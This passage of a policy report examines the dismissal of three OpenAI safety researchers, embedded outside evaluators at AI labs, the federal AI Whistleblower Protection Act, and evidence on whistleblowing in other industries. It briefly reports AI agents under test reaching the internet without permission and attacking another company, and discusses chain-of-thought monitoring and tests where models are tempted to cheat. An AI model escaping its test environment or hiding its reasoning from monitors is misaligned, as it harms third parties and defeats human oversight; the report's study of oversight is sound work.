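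The research leaders accepted part of this. They said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that preserving readable reasoning "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". But the researchers had wanted OpenAI itself to hold back from unreadable designs. A company that only supports an industry-wide commitment can still adopt such a design if a rival does so first. The research leaders did not mention written rules on outside contacts.

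On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman expressing concern that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers". As Constantin reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answers would show whether the firings were part of a pattern, which no individual employee can establish. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI had apparently not replied publicly by late November.

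### Secrets that outsiders may need to know

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. A competitor or foreign government that learned how Astra works could copy the technique without paying for the experiments that failed. Architectures are especially easy to leak, because a person can explain the main idea in a short conversation, while stealing the model means copying very large files. Aschenbrenner and Saunders, both critics of the company, had complained that it did not protect its technology well enough.

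Secrecy can also make AI safer. If rivals hear that a less readable design produces a more powerful model, they have a reason to adopt it, which would start the race that Pachocki fears.

But people who judge whether a lab can still monitor its models may need to know how those models work. Tests can replace some of this knowledge. An evaluator can give a model tasks that tempt it to cheat, then check how often someone reading its chain of thought notices the cheating. OpenAI has published such tests. They apply only to existing models, however, and a good result today does not show that the next design's chain of thought will be as readable. Balesni wanted companies to settle that question before training the model.

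Another problem with an agreement to avoid certain architectures is that someone has to describe them to competitors. Companies could instead agree on a minimum score in a shared test of readability, which would reveal no designs. But a lab would discover that its model had failed only after paying for the training, and would then be under great pressure to release it anyway.

### Ways to let outsiders in

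The easiest proposal to adopt is the call in the researchers' letter for written rules on outside contacts. Without such rules, Korbak had to decide for himself whether messaging a METR contractor on Signal was part of his job. A list of approved people, subjects and apps would have protected him if he had followed it, and given OpenAI a much stronger case against him if he had not. But a company can also use clear rules to block communication with outsiders, as some of the terms OpenAI later agreed with assessors show.

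Another proposal is to treat auditors almost like staff. On 12 September, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators and promised them "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that covered office space, hardware and internal systems. It told its employees to share information with METR's staff, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, including model architectures.

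This goes further than any other published arrangement, but the exception covers the subject the three researchers were campaigning on. METR could test whether Anthropic's current models reveal their reasoning, but it would struggle to warn that a planned design would not reveal its reasoning, unless it could infer this from other records.

OpenAI tried a more limited version. In October it said that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Redactions do less harm if readers know how much they affect the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

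On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce, which study whether AI systems deceive people or evade control, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems; most information from staff | No model architectures |
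| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Conversations only with approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models used only inside the company |
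| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen them over time. It presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

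The dismissals probably did not cause these limits. Balesni recalled that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. His recollection, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, suggests that the company was already offering much less than employee-like access. The three had feared that OpenAI would drop METR, but it kept METR on, though for a narrow first assessment.

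The agreements still contain some safeguards. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work at OpenAI, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce is taking no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, so that the committee sees the findings that the public cannot.

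Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that an investigation cannot be independent if the company approves the investigators and chooses whom they may interview. A security check on people who will handle valuable secrets is reasonable, and Transluce's agreement describes one. Control over interviews does more damage to independence because it limits what the assessors can learn about the company.

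### Could embedded evaluators replace leaks?

In the spring of 2026, two employees warned OpenAI's executives by e-mail about poor monitoring. An evaluator assigned to OpenAI's monitoring systems might well have found the same weakness, and could have described it with more authority than an anonymous source. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broad assessment of this kind but have not settled its scope.

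The evaluator would have been much less likely to discover that executives had heard the warning and put the release date first, because without access to e-mail or Slack it would have had to hear this from someone involved. The New York Times did not need OpenAI's permission to publish the exchange, but Apollo may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm the exchange, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

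Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Leaks have mostly been about that, including the superalignment team's missing chips and the rushed tests of GPT-4o. Evaluators can supply evidence about models that few leakers could gather, as they did in the Hugging Face case. But their reports are a poor substitute for leaks as evidence about managers' decisions, at least on the terms OpenAI has accepted so far.

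Evaluators also depend on lab employees, whom secrecy rules discourage from speaking. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and tell an assessor what is missing. An employee who knows that a worrying test exists can point an assessor to it without disclosing anything publicly. Korbak had done this kind of work for METR.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

OpenAI can lawfully dismiss a researcher without giving a reason, and Korbak says it gave none in writing. To win a case under California's SB 53, the researchers would first have to show that they made a protected report. Conversations with METR do not qualify. Balesni's discussions with a board member and an executive might qualify if he had good reason to believe that unreadable models posed a catastrophic risk. The federal bill before Congress would lower that threshold.

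He would then have to show that the report probably contributed to his dismissal. Timing usually helps employees show this, but it is weak evidence for safety researchers. Their job is to raise concerns, so almost any dismissal will come soon after a warning. If he succeeded, the burden of proof would pass to OpenAI, which would rely on the Signal chats and whatever else its investigators found.

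The best evidence would come from comparing the three researchers with their colleagues, some of whom the security team questioned in the same investigation. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if some of those questioned had also used unapproved apps to talk to outsiders, had never campaigned on safety, and had kept their jobs. It would look much stronger if OpenAI had dismissed product engineers for similar conduct. OpenAI holds those records, and many employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where the public would never see them.

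### Signs of a chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that since the firings, colleagues have been "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang as writing that the message to everyone still at the company was that "you could be next, without being told why". These accounts are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company, but they are plausible because employees had seen OpenAI dismiss the person it had appointed to work with METR. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

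Some staff kept talking. The Journal's account of the friction over METR's access, published weeks after the dismissals, drew on unnamed people familiar with the matter. But anonymous leaks can continue, or even increase, while staff become more cautious in open discussions. An employee who saw colleagues lose their jobs after talking to outsiders under their own names might decide that contacting a reporter anonymously was safer.

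Figures on internal reports before and after October would be better evidence, but OpenAI has published none. The assessors might also notice if employees were avoiding them. At Apollo, however, it would be hard to tell whether the dismissals were the cause, because the rules themselves deter employees from contacting the team. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved does so, Apollo must inform the company before they can have a substantive conversation.

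## The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

An OpenAI employee who is afraid to talk to an outside assessor could take the concern to a member of Congress, but no federal law would protect the employee for doing so unless the concern also involved something like securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would add that protection. He introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Congress had not passed it by the start of December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before a new Congress opens in January 2027.

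### Who could report, and what

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has three short sections. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Section 2(6) lists contractors explicitly, although Sayidali and colleagues praised a later version for "extending protection to contractors", which implies that the original left them out. The bill applies to businesses of any size that pay someone for work. SB 53 applies only to companies that train very large models, whereas the federal bill could also protect a nurse who reported a danger from a hospital's diagnostic software.

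An employee could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or near the state of the art. William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken GPT-4, which would have fitted this definition. A warning that agents might break out of a test usually would not, because nobody acquires the model.

An employee could also report an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. The term also covers a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may put national security or the public's health or safety in "substantial and specific danger". LawAI thinks the bill's most important effect would be to protect employees who warn of dangers even when they cannot point to a broken law. In every case, as under SB 53, a reasonable belief would be enough.

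Courts that apply the "substantial and specific danger" test to federal employees ask how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, had disclosed such a danger when she told the Washington Post that accidents were increasing on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The test therefore covers dangers short of a catastrophe, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, but the disclosure needs some detail. A researcher would probably fail the test by saying that advanced AI might one day escape human control, but would have a much better case if they could say which agents had reached the internet and who had ignored the alerts.

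The report would have to go to the US attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act specifies a "Federal" agency, but Grassley's bill leaves out that word, so a report to California's attorney general would probably count too. Reporters, the public and outside safety organisations are not on the list.

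### The complaint, the remedies and the ban on waivers

The bill takes many of its procedures from earlier laws. A dismissed employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, under a procedure that Congress created for airline workers in 2000. The burden of proof would work as it does under SB 53. Once the employee had shown that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to justify the dismissal with clear and convincing evidence. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

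Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that employees would have up to six years to file a lawsuit. They must file a complaint first, however, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for that. The bill sets no other deadline for the complaint, though Congress could add one in a single sentence. As the bill stands, an employee who spent four months negotiating with the company before filing a complaint might lose the right to sue years before the six-year limit.

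An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, only people who have reported to the SEC can get double back pay, but Grassley's bill would give it to an employee who had reported only to a manager.

The remedy may still be too small at a frontier lab, where much of the pay is in shares or similar units. An employee on the typical OpenAI package of 2024 would lose $800,000 in a year out of work. If a court counted only the $300,000 salary as back pay, doubling it would give $600,000, less than the loss. If the court counted the units as well, the employee would get $1.6 million. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes the units, and courts have often treated lost equity as too speculative to value, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues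 (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. An employee would have to risk reporting before knowing how a court would calculate back pay.

No contract or company policy could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first, so OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have blocked a claim under the bill. The ban on retaliation also covers "post-employment" conditions. It could be illegal for a lab to shut a former employee out of a share sale for writing to a senator, but the bill would not help someone shut out for publishing a critical article.

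### A warning about unmonitored agents

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to show what is missing from current law. They imagine an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told the government, and conclude that it is unclear whether the employee would have had any protection. That would depend on the state, who received the warning and its exact content.

Suppose that in May 2026 an engineer on a lab's safety team emails an executive to warn that agents under test have reached the internet without permission, that nobody is watching them closely, and that they are skilled enough at hacking to break into other organisations' systems. The executive replies that the tests cannot slow down because of the release date. In June the company fires the engineer.

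In California, the engineer would probably count as a "covered employee" under SB 53. The warning also describes a kind of event the law covers, an unsupervised cyberattack by a model. But the engineer would need reasonable cause to expect harm on the law's catastrophic scale, and few people could have argued that in May. If the company's published safety framework promised closer monitoring, the engineer would have a better argument that the company broke the law by ignoring the framework.

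New York's section 740 has a lower threshold, but it covers only danger to "public health or safety". A break-in at a software company threatens data and money more than anyone's safety. The engineer would have a stronger claim if the e-mail had mentioned hospitals or power companies. The federal bill also covers national security, which helps because foreign governments could exploit the same weaknesses. It also helps because a hacking agent does not choose targets by their importance to the public.

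Unlike New York's law, the federal bill also requires the engineer to report a failure to respond to the danger, and the first e-mail reports only the danger. If the company dismissed the engineer the next morning, its lawyers could argue that nobody had yet failed to respond. A second e-mail objecting to the executive's refusal to slow down would fit the text much better. A well-advised employee would therefore write twice, but most people who raise a concern at work do not consult a lawyer first.

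The company could also argue that it had responded appropriately. OpenAI had a monitoring tool that raised an alert on 27 June, and a lab in the same position would cite such a tool as evidence. The engineer could reply that the legal test is what the employee reasonably believed at the time. The July attack would make a jury more sympathetic to the engineer, but it should not change that test.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's section 740 | Federal bill |
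|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, current and former | Employees and contractors, current and former |
| Danger needed if no law was broken | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The same, or to national security, plus a failure to respond appropriately |
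| Warning an executive | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Warning a member of Congress | Unclear | Covered, normally after telling the employer | Covered |
| Warning a reporter or METR | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| First step after dismissal | Lawsuit | Lawsuit | Complaint to the Labor Department |

On balance, the engineer would do best under the federal bill if they worked in California, as most frontier lab staff do. In New York, the state law might be simpler to use, and the bill doesn't stop an employee from using both.

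### Would it have covered the three OpenAI researchers?

The bill has no clause on past conduct, so it would not help Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang even if Congress passed it this month. Even if it had been in force in the autumn, it would probably not have covered the conduct for which OpenAI says it dismissed them. According to the Wall Street Journal's first report, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company accused them of sharing information with "a third-party AI safety organization", which is not a regulator, a member of Congress or a colleague. The bill also protects people who assist an investigation, but only one by a government agency or Congress. Korbak's work with METR on the Hugging Face attack was part of a private investigation that OpenAI had agreed to.

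Their internal warnings come closer to being protected. Balesni says he discussed his proposal on unreadable reasoning with a board member and a senior executive, and the bill covers reports to the executive, at least. Unlike SB 53, it would not require him to show that dozens of people might die. But he was warning about designs that companies might adopt in future, and courts consider how likely and how near a danger is. OpenAI's chief scientist had also publicly agreed with the concern, so the company could say it was responding.

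Korbak's complaint that METR would not get enough access may be the strongest of the three cases. The agents had already attacked another company, so the danger was no longer hypothetical. He could argue that obstructing the investigation was a failure to respond to that danger. OpenAI would answer that it had brought in outside investigators, which few companies do, and that it limited their access to protect its intellectual property. Wang's best-known warning was signing "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement that the bill does not cover.

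If any of them did get past this stage, the bill would prevent OpenAI from insisting on private arbitration. To win before the Labor Department or a jury, OpenAI would also have to prove its reasons, and it has declined to give details of the breach of trust it alleges.

### What its supporters want to change

Much of the detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that three significant gaps remained, and that Congress could close them with tools already in other whistleblower laws. They and Mark Gitau had published a longer list of proposed amendments in July.

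Gitau and colleagues first propose deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say that no comparable federal statute contains this phrase, so courts would take years to decide what an appropriate response is. A company could also defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The worked example suggests they are right about the practical effect.

There is an argument for the wording, though. Safety researchers look for dangers all day, and without some limit every routine test report could become a protected disclosure. Almost anyone dismissed from a safety team would then have a plausible legal claim. Congress faced a similar problem with federal employees whose main job is to investigate wrongdoing, and it required them to provide extra proof that the employer acted in reprisal. That rule addresses the problem more directly than a test of the company's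 response does. It would also fit better with another of the July proposals, under which a court would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report.

The bill also protects reports of legal breaches only when the law is federal, but most of the safety duties that apply to frontier developers come from states. An employee who told the US attorney general that a lab had skipped a test required by SB 53 would also have to show a substantial and specific danger to be protected. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state AI laws to the bill. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, would create federal duties on safety plans and incident reports and, in its original form, override the state ones. If Congress passed both bills, skipping a test could become a breach of federal law that staff could report. If it passed only the FRONTIER Act, employees in California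 could lose the state duties whose breaches they can now report.

The bill has a more awkward gap in its coverage of outside evaluators. METR's staff work for METR, not the lab, often under a partnership in which the lab pays nothing. The bill would bar METR from dismissing an employee for reporting a lab to Congress, but if the lab ended the partnership in response, the evaluator would have no claim. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. They draw on the history of Sarbanes-Oxley, whose protections Congress and the Supreme Court both extended after narrow readings had excluded employees of subsidiaries and contractors.

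Other proposals deal with the pressures that stop people from reporting at all. The bill would make gag clauses unenforceable against whistleblowers, but companies could still write them, and an employee who did not know the law might obey one. The July analysis proposes banning such clauses, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for reports about securities. It also proposes protecting immigration status, since many lab researchers hold visas tied to their employer. People on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, while the Labor Department would have 180 days before the employee could go to court. Under the proposal, a whistleblower with a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, and longer while the complaint was pending.

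Gitau and colleagues also want temporary orders to keep whistleblowers in their jobs during a case. The airline procedure already lets the department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause. Federal judges have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, so a clear rule would still help.

The most ambitious proposed amendment would protect public disclosures when official channels have failed, would be futile, or could not act in time. Federal employees already have similar protection, so Gitau and colleagues go too far in calling this unprecedented in the US. Chambers went to a newspaper, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a government plan to cut marshals from overnight flights. No federal statute gives employees of private companies a comparable general right. The amendment might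 have given Balesni an argument, since he had raised his proposal internally before sending a version to an outside researcher.

### No reward, and no fine to pay it from

The bill offers whistleblowers no money beyond what they lost through retaliation. Legal 500 compares it to the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees, which is also designed to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Grassley's bill creates no penalties from which the government could pay awards like those the SEC gives whistleblowers.

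This is a real weakness for someone who has several million dollars in equity and works in a small field with few other employers. Even full compensation for lost salary would not make up for becoming unemployable. But a reward would have to be tied to a legal violation, and the bill's most useful feature is that it protects people who report dangers that break no law. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for retaliation of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison for managers who knowingly retaliate. They do not propose giving whistleblowers a share of the fines.

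Some whistleblowers could receive money under other laws. The False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A lab that won a federal contract by misrepresenting its safety tests could face such a suit. An employee who reported securities fraud could still seek an SEC award.

The bill also creates no office to receive reports or act on them. It refers to "the appropriate regulatory official", but no federal agency regulates frontier models. Saunders had asked for an expert government contact, but an employee would instead have a senator's office, whose staff might not understand a technical warning and could not stop a test. Senator Coons's office (2025) quotes Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that tech companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators do. Protecting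 whistleblowers would narrow that gap only if someone in government could use their reports.

### Secrets, national security and weak claims

The bill would protect disclosures only to a short list of recipients, which is the best answer to the labs' objection that whistleblower laws might expose trade secrets. It would not protect an employee who gave a model's design to a competitor or posted it online, and companies in many other industries already disclose secrets to regulators.

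The worry about leaked trade secrets is more reasonable when employees disclose to Congress. An employee could give information to any of its 535 voting members, and the bill does not require them to keep it confidential. Congress could ask whistleblowers to mark trade secrets and require congressional offices to protect the marked material, which would put very little burden on whistleblowers.

The bill protects only a "lawful act", and it leaves trade-secret law as it is. That law gives immunity only for reports of a suspected violation of law, so someone who reveals a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. A company could then argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill did not apply. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but a cautious lawyer would have to mention the risk. Congress could remove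 the doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

The bill encourages staff to report weak defences against foreign spies. Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI punished him for raising this issue. The bill has no provisions on classified information, which some lab employees handle in work for the government. The word "lawful" probably excludes leaking it, but the bill gives no guidance on where an employee could report a danger in a classified project.

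Frivolous claims seem the least serious of the three fears. Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department must dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the employee makes an initial case that the report contributed to the punishment. It can also order someone who complains in bad faith to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. Experience suggests that the department is more likely to dismiss too many complaints than too few. Gitau and colleagues note that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. A lab would still have to pay to defend itself against a weak claim that got through, though the cost would be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

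### Through Congress, 2025 to December 2026

The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, so he did not control whether or when the bill would get a vote. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who trained as a computer engineer, co-sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460.

Later in 2025, 22 organisations wrote to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate HELP Committee, in support of the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, lists the signatories, which include the National Whistleblower Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode, whose general counsel OpenAI had subpoenaed, but no AI developers. The organisations argued that insiders had usually warned about AI before regulators did, often about conduct that was dangerous but still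 legal.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than 60 years. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The same month Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft with its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues called that version a step forward only "to an extent".

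The draft soon became hard to follow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it was split into 11 bills so that each could go to the right House committee, and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier models went into the separate FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

In late September, shortly before senators left to campaign in the midterm elections, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reported. This procedure skips the usual debate and votes, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about a different bill. Legal 500 doesn't say who objected. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked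 attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's was probably one of them. If so, a member of his own party stopped the bill, which had three Republican sponsors.

The reason also has to be inferred. It may be loyalty to the White House, which has resisted new rules for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. That bill also required companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, so the whistleblower clause may not have been what the White House disliked. An objector might also have wanted a committee to examine the federal bill first. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate agreed without objection to take up another whistleblower bill, for federal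 contractors, that a committee had already amended and reported. But that bill dealt with reprisals ordered by federal employees and put no new burden on the technology industry.

S. 1792 was still pending in early November and had little chance of passing on its own before the end of the year. It had a better chance as part of the defence bill. That bill's final text was still unsettled at the start of December, when House leaders of both parties were backing the addition of new limits on chip exports to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Filing an amendment does not put it in the bill, so the whistleblower language could become law this way only if the final text included it.

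If it does not, Grassley or someone else will have to reintroduce the bill after the new Congress convenes on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Democrats, who have promised to investigate AI companies, will then control both chambers and choose the chairman of the HELP Committee. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive, possibly without Obernolte's support. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would still need at least four Republicans to end debate on a contested bill, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

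## What other industries show about insiders and reporters as a check

Grassley's bill offers AI whistleblowers no reward and creates no agency to act on their reports. Whistleblowers in finance, health care and workplace safety have had one or both for decades, so researchers can measure what insiders and reporters achieve there. The results are mostly encouraging but hard to apply to AI labs, because nearly all the studies count violations of rules that frontier developers do not face.

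### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out the weak ones, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. The company's own managers or directors did so in 64 cases. The table covers the other 152, and its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

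| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| The press | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| The SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11.2% | 7.6% |

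Employees exposed more frauds than the auditors or the SEC did. Reporters did best in the biggest cases, probably because exposing a famous company helps a career most. The figures may understate what employees contributed, because Dyck and colleagues credited the press only when an article gave no other source, and an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter in some of those cases. By the same rule, most of the stories about rushed testing at OpenAI would count as employee cases, since the articles cited unnamed staff. The sample also includes only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden.

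Money made a large difference. Whistleblowers who use the False Claims Act receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. The Act is easiest to use in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds (7 of 17) and 14 per cent of the others (19 of 135). The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and for how hierarchical an industry's companies were. But seven cases are few, and health care workers may have other reasons to speak up, such as concern for patients.

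Most employees could expect no such reward. Among those whose names became public, 82 per cent said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers hid their identity. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees new job protection in 2002, but their share of cases then fell from 18 to 13 per cent. Only five employee cases came after the law, so the fall could be chance. Still, there is no sign that job protection alone brought more people forward, and job protection is most of what SB 53 and the federal bill offer.

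Equity discourages employees from reporting even when nobody threatens to take it away. *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (Athens CEO, 2016) describes research which found that companies often grant stock options to ordinary staff to discourage them from publicly reporting financial violations. AI labs have a more obvious reason to pay in shares because they compete for researchers. The effect on staff may be similar, because an employee with millions of dollars in equity loses money if a scandal lowers the company's value.

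### Do companies behave better afterwards?

Several studies suggest that companies behave better after an employee reports misconduct, at least in their finances. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that after an employee's allegation, companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. The effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. According to Newswise, the sample was 317 large listed companies whose staff had filed retaliation complaints between 2003 and 2010 with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. POGO, a watchdog group, noted that the study left out whistleblowers who filed no complaint. Employees may also speak up when conduct is at its worst, in which case some improvement would have followed anyway.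 Wilde's explanation is that after a complaint, managers realize that the SEC or another regulator may look at them more closely.

The largest estimate comes from Leder-Luis (2023). *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examines four groups of successful False Claims Act lawsuits over Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. For each group, it compares spending on the type of treatment at issue with spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect. It estimates that the lawsuits saved $18.9 billion over five years, about ten times the $1.9 billion that the companies paid in settlements. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all such whistleblower cases in 2018.

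Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful lawsuits, so a typical one surely saves less. His cost figure also leaves out what companies spend defending themselves. That omission matters if David Ogden, a lawyer who represents such companies, was right to argue in PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?* that most of these cases fail because so many have no merit.

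Research by Lee, summarised by Chicago Booth, provides better evidence that the rewards themselves prevent fraud. Some states pay people who report fraud at any company whose shares the state pension fund owns, wherever the company is based, so a company could come under such a law without changing anything about itself. Lee found that the laws deterred fraud, and that auditors' fees fell by about 5 per cent once a client came under one, perhaps because the auditors saw less risk.

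The SEC's reward programme had a similar effect, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018). Related research it describes found that companies that had lobbied over the programme had weaker internal compliance systems than others, and their reporting channels were less independent. The same may be true of AI labs that lobby against whistleblower laws and point to their internal hotlines.

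Whistleblowers also seem to make punishment harsher. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) links their involvement to larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Companies paid an average of $39.18 million when a whistleblower was involved and $8.72 million when none was, according to *Jaron Wilde*, a profile of one of the researchers. Prison sentences averaged 42 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without. The researchers controlled for other factors, but whistleblowers may still be drawn to the worst cases. The study covers only cases in which a government agency had already decided to act.

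### Tips to inspectors and the loss of local newspapers

The closest evidence on safety is about OSHA, which can inspect a workplace after a tip from an employee. OSHA had a rule that it issued a press release only when a fine exceeded a set amount. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses this rule to compare counties where OSHA had publicised a fine with counties in the same state where a fine had fallen below that amount. The data cover 554 press releases and more than a million tips between 2003 and 2023.

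After an OSHA press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 per cent, inspections by 14 per cent, and violations and penalties by 21 per cent. Injuries fell over the following two years. The totals are modest, at about 400 extra tips, 172 extra inspections and 144 fewer injuries, but press releases cost very little. Tips rose significantly only when news outlets covered the release, and the effect faded after about six months. The effect was concentrated in states with strong unions, where workers have less reason to fear retaliation, and also in areas far from OSHA's offices, where inspectors visit less often.

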